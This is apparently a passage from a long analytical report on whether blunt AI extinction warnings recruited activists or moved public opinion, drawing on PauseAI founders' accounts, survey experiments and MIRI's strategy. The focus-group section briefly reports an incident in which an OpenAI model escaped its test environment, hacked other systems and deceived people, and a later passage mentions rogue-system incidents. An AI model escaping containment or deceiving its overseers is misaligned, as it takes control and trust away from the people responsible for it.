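Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* says he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. By his own account, this was not a direct result of the pause letter and the TIME article, although it looks like one because they had appeared two months earlier.

In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview, Meindertsma said that for about seven years he had thought of AI safety as an interesting abstraction that somebody else would have to deal with. Then "GPT-3, GPT-4 happened", and he began to feel that the danger could arrive in his own lifetime. He cried every few days for about two months, and compared the experience to being diagnosed with a dangerous disease. He didn't name any article, letter or speaker as the trigger.

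Meindertsma's account resembles Yoshua Bengio's, in which a model gave urgency to arguments that had made sense for years. But Meindertsma was not certain of the timing. He placed the start of his grief around the launch of GPT-4 and added, "I think that was it". The pause letter, the TIME article and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation all came within two months of that launch. Any of these could have deepened his alarm without standing out in his memory a year later.

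The pause letter did give Meindertsma a name for the group, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), but he didn't adopt its demand for a six-month pause. PauseAI wants the largest systems paused until developers can prove them safe, though Meindertsma admits he doesn't know exactly how to define that. This is closer to Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium, but Meindertsma may have reached it on his own, since six months is an odd length of time to ask for if the danger is extinction.

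Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, gives the letter more credit. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and was working at a think tank. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from around the start of 2024, she said she had been hearing about AI safety through effective altruism for ten years but did not work on it until April 2023, "with the FLI [Future of Life Institute] pause letter". She was impressed by the polls that followed, which showed strong public support for regulating AI, contradicting the safety experts who thought the subject too weird for the public.

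Elmore has told much the same story elsewhere. In a reply to a reader, she wrote that she took the word "pause" from the letter and was "very inspired by the polls". In *Holly Elmore*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of her, she says that after the letter she saw an approach that nobody was trying. The institute has a stake in this story because it published the letter and helps fund both PauseAI groups. But someone inventing a story to flatter the institute would not emphasize the polls as Elmore does.

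Her account fits the permission effect quite well. She already knew the arguments, and she acted when she learned how many other people agreed, as some participants in the Pittsburgh experiment did. But she credits the milder of the two famous warnings, and mainly for prompting pollsters to ask a question.

Elmore also said she knew campaigning was the right next step once it was clear to her that the Overton window had shifted. Her account is good evidence that the shift had consequences, since there is now an American pause movement partly because she noticed it. But she describes the shift as having already happened, so her account is poor evidence about what caused it.

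### Recruits who came by another route

Some people became worried without any of the blunt warnings. In March 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein argued in the New York Times, in a far more measured tone than Yudkowsky's, that nobody really understands how these AI systems work. A reader outside the field told a friend that it was the scariest article she had read so far and that she had not been taking the subject very seriously. She did not change jobs, so she would not appear in any count of recruits.

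Mike, a later convert, did change his career plans. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, he writes that he used to find extinction implausible, as he supposes most people do. In May 2025 he read "AI 2027", a scenario about AI development and the rivalry between countries over the next few years, and found it scary. He then read books and research papers, took a course and decided to move into AI safety. By his account, the scenario made him curious and months of study convinced him, though he would probably name "AI 2027" if asked for a single cause.

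To persuade other skeptics, Mike first quotes Hinton, Bengio, and Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger, then explains how an AI could escape control. Yudkowsky appears near the end. Mike, a newcomer who had recently been a skeptic himself, thus judged that eminent scientists and a company head would work best on people like him. He may be wrong, but his choice fits the view that trusted messengers matter more than blunt ones.

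These stories contain several different kinds of evidence, which a simple list of recruits would mix together.

| Person | What they name as the trigger | How long they had known the subject | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman | The TIME article | Apparently new to it | Started a podcast on extinction |
| Adams and Hoffman | The interview with Yudkowsky | Already wanted an episode on AI | Further coverage, a share of proceeds to MIRI |
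| Meindertsma | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | About seven years | Founded PauseAI |
| Elmore | Polls after the pause letter | About ten years | Founded PauseAI US |
| Mike | "AI 2027" | Had dismissed it as science fiction | Began moving his career into AI safety |

Only the people in the first two rows credit the fully blunt message. The people who built the pause movement credit a product and a set of polls.

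### PauseAI grew late

PauseAI stayed very small for about two years, which suggests that the warnings of spring 2023 did not recruit large numbers of campaigners, since it was the obvious group for them to join. Seven people came to its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which Meindertsma remembers as the location of a talk by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Elmore's first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, drew 25. In April 2024, Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI had about 800 people on its Discord chat server. In an undated list of achievements, PauseAI reports more than 2,000 members there and more than 100 volunteers, so most people who joined the chat did not go on to volunteer.

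PauseAI's British branch has published the most about its growth. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) says that a year earlier its largest protest had attracted fewer than 50 people. On February 28, 2026, it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a newer group concerned with the harms AI already causes. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300, while Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 at the peak and cites Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. The two groups turned out in roughly equal numbers, so perhaps half the marchers had come mainly about present harms. On November 21, around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

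The British organizers calculated that attendance had doubled about every seven months. A filmmaker whose documentary they had shown in Parliament questioned the trend in the comments, noting that one protest in February 2025 had been unusually small and that the 2026 march was a joint event. The group's director conceded most of this. He said he had been busy in February 2025 and that attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organizing. He didn't want anyone to treat the seven-month figure as precise. Crowd sizes therefore reflect the organizers' effort as well as the public's worry.

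PauseAI UK thinks that "AI progress itself will be the primary driver" of its growth, rather than warnings. It pictures the population as a bell curve of how much evidence each person needs before becoming concerned. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold, and the group sees its job as being easy to find when they do. It also tries to sound more measured than a typical campaign and uses worries about jobs to introduce the subject of extinction. Its view of warnings is striking because its cause takes its name from one, and it would benefit from claiming that they work. However, it says other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication, so it may be leaving the persuasion to them rather than denying that it helps.

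The late growth is evidence against the idea that the 2023 warnings directly produced a mass movement. A defender of blunt messaging could reply that the first recruits mattered most because they built something for later ones to join. Without Meindertsma and Elmore, someone who became frightened in 2026 might have had no rally to attend. This is plausible, but then the credit belongs to whatever moved those two founders, and neither of them names a blunt warning as the cause.

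The movement also remains small. The British director counted about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes campaigning groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Vael Gates used to run one such group, and the post is an appeal for money, so its gloomy assessment is unsurprising.

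### Why recruits' stories can't settle the question

The accounts show that blunt warnings moved some people. Sherman has no obvious reason to make up his story, and one true case is enough to refute the claim that such warnings only put people off. But the people who were put off matter just as much, and they are likely to be missing from the record. Someone who read the TIME article, decided that people worried about AI were cranks and never thought about the subject again is unlikely to describe that reaction in public.

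An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a campaign group normally gains 20 members a month. In March, an impressive new AI model is released, and a famous blunt warning appears just afterward. In April, 60 people join, and 40 of them say they joined because of the warning. The group would naturally call the warning a success. The table gives two possible histories that would produce these figures.

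| Invented figures for April | If the warning helped | If the warning hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Would have joined without the warning | 30 | 80 |
| Of those, put off by the warning | 5 | 35 |
| Joined only because of the warning | 35 | 15 |
| **Actually joined** | **60** | **60** |
| Say the warning brought them | 40 | 40 |
| **Net effect of the warning** | **+30** | **−20** |

In the second history, the new model alone would have brought in 80 people, but the warning made the cause look ridiculous to 35 of them, and they stayed away. Recruitment still tripled. Of the 40 members who credit the warning, 25 would have joined anyway, but they read it shortly before joining and sincerely remember it as the reason. Interviewing every member would not show which history was true, because the 35 who stayed away are not members.

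Meindertsma gives one of the few accounts of people like them. When he tells others about extinction risk, he said, some call it science fiction, some say they would rather not think about it, and some reply that it wouldn't matter because everyone would be dead. He regards these answers as ways of coping, though some of his listeners may simply have disagreed with him. He also thinks people are more likely to believe bad news if they are also told about something they can do, which would favor a warning that comes with a practical request. Yudkowsky's article did make a demand, but only governments could carry it out.

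A count of recruits also doesn't distinguish those who help a campaign from those who harm it. In April 2026, after an attack on Altman's home, it emerged that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. Fortune reports that the group condemned the violence and said he was never a member. There is no evidence that a 2023 warning drew him there. But a count of the server's users would have included him, and one violent sympathizer can do more harm to a peaceful campaign than many volunteers can repair.

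A survey could improve on scattered interviews if it covered more than where people first heard of AI risk, since Meindertsma and Elmore first heard of it seven and ten years, respectively, before they acted. It would be better to ask people soon after they join, with separate questions about when they first heard the argument, when they began to act, and what happened in the month before they acted. Comparing PauseAI's membership before and after the warnings is impossible because the group did not exist until May 2023. Any survey of members would also need a second sample of people who heard a blunt warning but did not act.

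## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to audiences, 2023 to 2026

In an experiment, researchers can count the people a warning puts off by showing it to a whole group and asking everyone what they think, including those who found it ridiculous. Several teams have done this since 2023, and one tested Yudkowsky's TIME article within weeks of its publication.

### News items tested on paid readers

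In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, ran seven surveys. In each, 50 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, saw one real news item about the dangers of AI. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as higher if AI joined the list or moved up it.

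| News item | Participants with higher awareness | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC on Gary Marcus's case for a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
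| Fox News article on Hinton's "not inconceivable" | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video of the White House briefing | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

On average, the estimates of danger rose more among Yudkowsky's readers than in any other group, and they did not recoil from him. Their concern rose about as much as that of people who read or watched calmer items. Even the video of the White House briefing, which included laughter, raised the mean estimate by about 8 points. The median barely moved, so a few viewers probably changed their minds a lot while most did not.

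The two TIME articles allow a rough comparison of blunt and milder warnings in the same magazine. In the milder one, Barten, who heads the Observatory, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever. Yudkowsky's article raised estimates nearly three times as much as theirs did, which slightly favors the blunt version. But the articles differed in argument as well as language, and in a group of 50, a few people can change the mean substantially.

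Barten has doubts about asking people for probabilities. A reader of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a later post about the surveys, objected to judging awareness by rankings. Barten replied that many people will just give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they don't see the danger at all. So Yudkowsky's article did best on the measure the Observatory trusts less. On awareness it tied with CNN and CNBC, and The Economist led all three by two readers out of 50.

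The Observatory stresses trust in the outlet instead. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with an average of about 58% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised awareness least. The Fox results may reflect who took part, and Fox's own viewers might have responded quite differently. A commenter on *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), Barten's account of the group's previous study, warned that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

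The previous study used the same design with 500 American and Dutch participants, whose mean estimate of the risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Neither study had a control group. People who have just read about AI extinction will have AI in mind when asked to name three ways humanity could end, whether or not they believe the article. The results are good evidence that readers absorbed the message, but weaker evidence that they accepted it.

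### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

A much larger study did have a control group. It tested critics' charge that the pause letter was a distraction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

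The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences between outlets would not affect the results. One group read five items about catastrophic risks, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

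The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller increase could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

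In the second experiment, however, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms.

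This counts against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they heard about last. But participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, while newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees have limited time. Critics of the pause letter were at least as worried about editors and legislators as about the public, and the experiments did not test editors or legislators.

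The critics also said that extinction warnings shift blame from companies to machines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) contains some relevant evidence, though the study was mainly about something else. The researchers gave 97 Americans three articles about catastrophic risks from AI and asked them, before and after reading, to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. The data favored little or no change in the responsibility readers assigned to users and developers, and were inconclusive about the AI system.

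The same readers also became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. This loss of confidence is awkward for campaigners, because testing was a large part of what governments agreed to in 2023. A frightened public might demand something stronger than tests, as Yudkowsky hoped, or it might decide that tests are pointless.

### A talk at Harvard

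Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. To measure the event's effect, Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same survey before and after, and 89 of the roughly 180 people who came completed it both times.

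The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ones. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

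Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The experts had started out no more worried than the rest, so they had room to raise their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have engaged more with some of the objections, such as the argument that a model trained on human writing might be better at understanding human goals, but ten people are too few to tell.

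This pattern is encouraging for defenders of blunt messaging because a mass audience consists largely of newcomers. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of all respondents agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The survey had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who walked out in irritation.

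It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from bluntness. The audience heard an hour of argument, most of it in conversation with someone who pushed back, which is very different from seeing only the book's title on a poster.

### Blunt or hedged wording

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published by AI Impacts in 2024, is the most direct test of hedging but also one of the least rigorous. It describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument for worrying about it, and estimated the chance again. In the first round, a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. Seven people raised their estimates and 21 lowered them, often while describing the argument as fairly compelling. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments,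 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the mean rose by about 1.3 points.

So a speaker who fairly lists the objections may leave an audience less worried than before, which is roughly what defenders of blunt messaging fear about hedging. The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though it heard objections too, but Soares was there to answer them. One reader of the AI Impacts results proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the effect would disappear.

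This poll is weak evidence, partly because only 40 people took part in the round with counterarguments. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument as a control, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, and it raised estimates more than two of the others did, so some of the measured change must be noise.

Other research suggests that a warning's subject matters more than its style. In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, half of which described it in human terms, such as how it "thinks". The human terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions, whereas the articles about catastrophe changed some opinions a good deal. Describing AI in human terms is different from saying that everyone will die, but the result is a reason to doubt that small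 changes of wording have much effect.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think extinction is the wrong subject for a campaign. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

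This is the strongest experimental evidence against building a mass movement around extinction. It is less informative about bluntness, since the study compared different themes rather than blunt and cautious warnings. Because participants had to choose between messages, one theme was bound to finish last even if all six would have moved people to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that a line as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defensive about their own deaths, so that they notice it and then dismiss it. They infer this from research on reminders of mortality, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for it with AI warnings. The Observatory's readers and the Harvard audience didn't react that way, at least not in the first few minutes. But by saying that people notice the line, Trippenbach and colleagues concede that boldness catches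 public attention, which is half of what the attention defense claims.

### Scientists, company heads and a real incident

Evidence is mixed on whether an extinction warning works better when it comes from an eminent source, as it should if trusted messengers moved the Overton window in 2023. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion performed worst. Participants were told that experts put substantial odds, such as 5%, on human extinction. A commenter pointed out that participants' own estimates were already higher, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. An expert's estimate can apparently reassure people who were more worried than the expert.

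In the Observatory's earlier study, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning did especially well, and one reader attributed this to his reputation as a genius. Another replied that a CNBC article about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and a very good speaker.

AI researchers themselves seem hard to persuade, whatever the approach. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages: one by Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology in general, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the four didn't differ significantly in how much they changed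 readers' opinions. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the most recent test, in which focus groups of Americans gave continuous reactions to a script about AI risk. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Talk of catastrophe then no longer sounded like fearmongering, and many participants were horrified.

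Focus groups are not a randomised experiment, and the August script also differed in other ways, such as openly admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the change supports the skeptics' view that events matter more than warnings. It also partly supports the defenders, because an alarming event can fail to alarm people if nobody brings it to their attention, and most participants had not heard of the incident until Engagious described it to them.

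The July groups also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and tighter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of voters generally, extinction warnings may not be needed to win support for moderate regulation. But it's hard to see why anyone would accept Yudkowsky's worldwide moratorium without believing in the danger.

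### Reach and persuasion

Participants in these studies encountered the warning because they were recruited or had gone to a lecture to hear it. The studies therefore measure persuasion among people who are already listening, whereas the attention defense is about how many people start listening and what they then feel able to say.

Roughly, the total effect of a warning is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each of them. The Guardian's worst-case article had five times as many readers as its companion. A blunt warning with the same advantage over a hedged one could be only a quarter as persuasive per reader and still achieve more in total. But if it put the average reader off, reaching five times as many people would do five times the damage. The experiments are useful here mainly because they make it look unlikely that blunt warnings put the average reader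 off. Average effects on worry were usually small, but most were increases.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of participants who named AI, unprompted, among their three most likely causes of extinction. This comes closer to measuring reach than the Observatory's other measures because it records what people think before they see an article.

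| Survey date | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The rise to 12% came in the same months as the Bing episode, GPT-4, the pause letter and the TIME article, so the surveys can't separate their effects. The Observatory suspected that the cause was coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of participants in every April survey had heard of. Over the next year Hinton left Google, the extinction statement appeared and governments met at Bletchley Park, yet the figure rose by only three points, which could easily be sampling error. Neither blunt nor eminent speakers seem to have put AI extinction at the front of many people's minds in 2023. The Observatory tentatively attributes the much faster rise in 2026 to progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue systems, along with the media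 attention they received.

But poll answers like these are private, and a subject can become respectable among reporters and officials while most voters seldom think about it.

Research on climate protest bears more directly on how the public reacts. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an "activist's dilemma", in which moderate protests go unnoticed while extreme ones win attention and lose support. The experiments it reports partly fit this. People supported extreme protesters less, but in one experiment, reading about extreme protests left them more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act, than reading about moderate ones. If blunt AI warnings work the same way, an audience could dislike Yudkowsky and still worry more about AI because of him.

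A British survey tested for a radical flank effect after the campaign group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London. *Radical tactics can increase support* reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The survey also found a trend towards polarisation. In 2023, a similar survey would have had only hours to measure opinion between the news of the pause letter and Yudkowsky's reply.

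### An experiment on what becomes sayable

None of the AI studies tests whether a blunt warning makes other people more willing to speak. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal by a communications specialist who has worked on climate change, found no organisation that both researches AI messages and trains the people who deliver them, so the gap is perhaps unsurprising. The Pittsburgh experiment on immigration offers a model for such a test.

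Researchers would recruit people who had said privately in an earlier survey that they worry about extinction from AI, ideally in a profession where saying so carries some risk, such as journalism or government. One third would read a blunt article, one third a hedged article by the same writer with the same facts, and one third something unrelated. Everyone would then be invited to sign a mild statement on AI risk. Half of each group would believe that their colleagues would see their names, and the other half that nobody would.

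The key measure is the gap between private and public signing. If the blunt article makes people feel free to speak, it should shrink that gap more than the hedged article does, even if private signing stays the same. If it only persuades people, private and public signing should rise together. If it makes the subject embarrassing, public signing should fall while private signing holds steady.

Such an experiment would need about 12,000 participants, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across three experiments. This estimate assumes that 36% of participants would sign in private after either article, that 30% would sign publicly after the hedged one, and that 36% would sign publicly after the blunt one. Detecting this effect with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 2,000 people in each of the six groups. Two more groups could read that a thousand scientists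 had signed, to test whether one person's example makes participants as willing to sign publicly as a crowd's does.

Measuring a warning's reach would take a field experiment like the one King, Schneer and White ran with American news outlets. Outlets could agree to publish a blunt warning in some weeks and a hedged one in others, chosen at random. Researchers would count readers and how often other reporters and politicians raised extinction in the following days. They would struggle to find editors willing to leave that choice to chance, and would find it even harder to recreate the conditions of early 2023. Worried people who kept quiet then have since seen Nobel laureates and prime ministers discuss extinction, so a blunt article today can do much less to get such people talking.

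## The dispute over whether bluntness deserves the credit, 2023 to 2025

Nobody has run such an experiment, so people have argued from what they saw in 2023. MIRI had to choose between continuing its research and talking to the public without waiting for better evidence. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would come first.

In this document, MIRI credited ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio with changing the public conversation. It also listed the surprisingly good reception of Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and TIME article among its reasons for moving into public communication.

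Yudkowsky's two warnings therefore appear as evidence of how people respond to the argument, not as causes of the shift. The attention defense depends on who got people to listen. An organisation choosing its next project can leave that question open, but it has to know whether people will listen from now on.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented from the decision in a footnote, arguing that research was the institute's real strength. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from making philosophical arguments to the public. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but had a better chance than anything else MIRI knew of. He wanted laws and precedents in place in case a smaller AI disaster later alarmed governments.

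### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager said the institute wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it, and that its goal was a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. People had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, and to build up credibility without losing any by sounding weird. MIRI rejected the advice for three reasons.

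MIRI chose to be blunt partly because plenty of other organisations were already being diplomatic. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so few were stating the view candidly. MIRI also thought audiences were numb to ordinary political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Probably the most important reason, in MIRI's view, was that a halt is an enormous thing to ask for, and governments would agree to one only if they understood that the alternative would kill everyone.

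Only the first of these reasons depends on what other people are saying. On that reasoning, bluntness is most useful while others stay diplomatic. The last reason depends on what a group is demanding, so it gives a group that wants only safety testing little reason to be blunt.

MIRI expected its approach to set it back, at least in the short term, because people might take the organization less seriously or stop inviting it. It also admitted that it was hard to measure how well articles, podcasts and interviews worked, so it was trying all of them. It did not plan to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

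### Endorsements and a dinner

By mid-2025 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wanted everyone who worries about AI to speak plainly about it, including people who work in policy. In *A case for courage*, published by MIRI, he accuses many of them of cowardice. His complaint is about what they say, not their tone, and he accepts that sounding arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. His argument therefore supports saying "extinction" openly, but doesn't defend everything people dislike about Yudkowsky's writing.

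His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it was published. He is unusually open about who didn't reply.

| Whom Soares and Yudkowsky approached | Response, according to MIRI |
|---|---|
| Celebrities they had no connection to | Few replied |
| Media personalities who don't endorse books | Many offered an invitation to their shows instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
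| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, some praised the book privately |
| About seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one a qualified statement, one had no time |
| Well-known people reached through distant acquaintances | Nearly all took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book |

This is good evidence that a blunt book didn't repel serious people outside the field. The national security result is the most impressive, because those readers had careers to protect and no obvious reason to please MIRI. But nobody sent them a hedged version of the same book for comparison, so they may have liked the argument and put up with the bluntness.

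Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger fear, that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

The story is embarrassing for the guests, who had completely misjudged their audience. It is weaker evidence of what bluntness can do, because the official was already alarmed and said so after hearing only timid remarks. The official might not have said the same on television. Soares writes that none of the members of Congress who privately praised the book would yet endorse it in public, so the permission effect had not reached them more than two years after the TIME article.

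### Would a blunter SB 1047 have passed?

Soares's other example is the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Soares had urged friends who were helping to draft the bill to name the threat of extinction and ask for rules strong enough to prevent it, but they didn't. After the veto, one of them concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, reasoning that the bill was only slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

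Soares drew the opposite lesson. He points to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect the big companies from new competitors. Neither was talking about extinction. Soares thinks politicians saw an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry because the bill looked like one. In his view, people notice the mismatch when someone warns that everyone is about to die but asks for annual reports.

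Soares says the bill more or less required annual safety reports, but it required a good deal more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. Cruz and Vance also had no vote on a California bill. The state legislature passed it, and its supporters still needed to convince Newsom.

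Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. Soares's version, aimed squarely at extinction, would probably have concentrated on those same models, so it would have had the same flaw if Newsom meant what he wrote. Governors don't have to give their real reasons, and technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, but it is hard to see which opponents a tougher bill would have won over.

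A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). It requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, but it doesn't require the safety testing that SB 1047 did, and its enforcement is weaker (Edwards, *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, 2025). This is roughly what Soares's friend would have predicted. It isn't a clean test, because a year had passed, Newsom had brought in experts to advise the state in the meantime, and nobody has tried a blunt bill.

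Soares has since said that, as far as he remembers, he expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allows that this could be hindsight. The disagreement is then about the bill's purpose. He thinks SB 1047 did the conversation little good and possibly real harm, because it implied that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that it had inspired a national movement. Neither is a neutral witness, since Calvin was consoling supporters and Newsom was softening a refusal, but a cautious bill clearly could attract attention.

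Soares's friend said the endorsements were slightly breaking their model of where the Overton window was. The friend added, in a caveat Soares prints in a footnote, that they had at most seen courage work in 2025, which did not necessarily mean it would have worked in 2023.

The caveat matters a great deal to the attention defense, which is about 2023, because the blunt messaging of 2025 drew on authority that other people had given the subject since then. Soares himself advises readers who meet a dismissive listener to ask what the listener knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Nobody could have used that line when Yudkowsky spoke to Bankless. Hinton had not yet gone public, the company heads had not signed the extinction statement, and Hinton's Nobel Prize was more than a year away.

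Some of Soares's critics say that opinion in Washington moved almost entirely because AI got better. He answers that congressional staff were already receptive when he started meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the Chinese model DeepSeek alarmed Washington. The timing rules out later models as the cause, but not ChatGPT or GPT-4.

### "Bombing datacenters"

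Trevor Levin, who writes on AI policy as tlevin, thinks the Overton window is a misleading metaphor. In *tlevin's shortform*, a series of short posts, he argues that radical proposals can accidentally narrow the range of acceptable ideas, whereas people don't usually close a real window while trying to open it. Officials have little time and judge ideas by signs of credibility and consensus, so one extreme demand can make its whole side look unreasonable. He prefers the metaphor of a ratchet, in which each small, hard-to-reverse win makes the next request smaller. His model is the American farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* similarly favors advocates who find out what existing law lets a president do.

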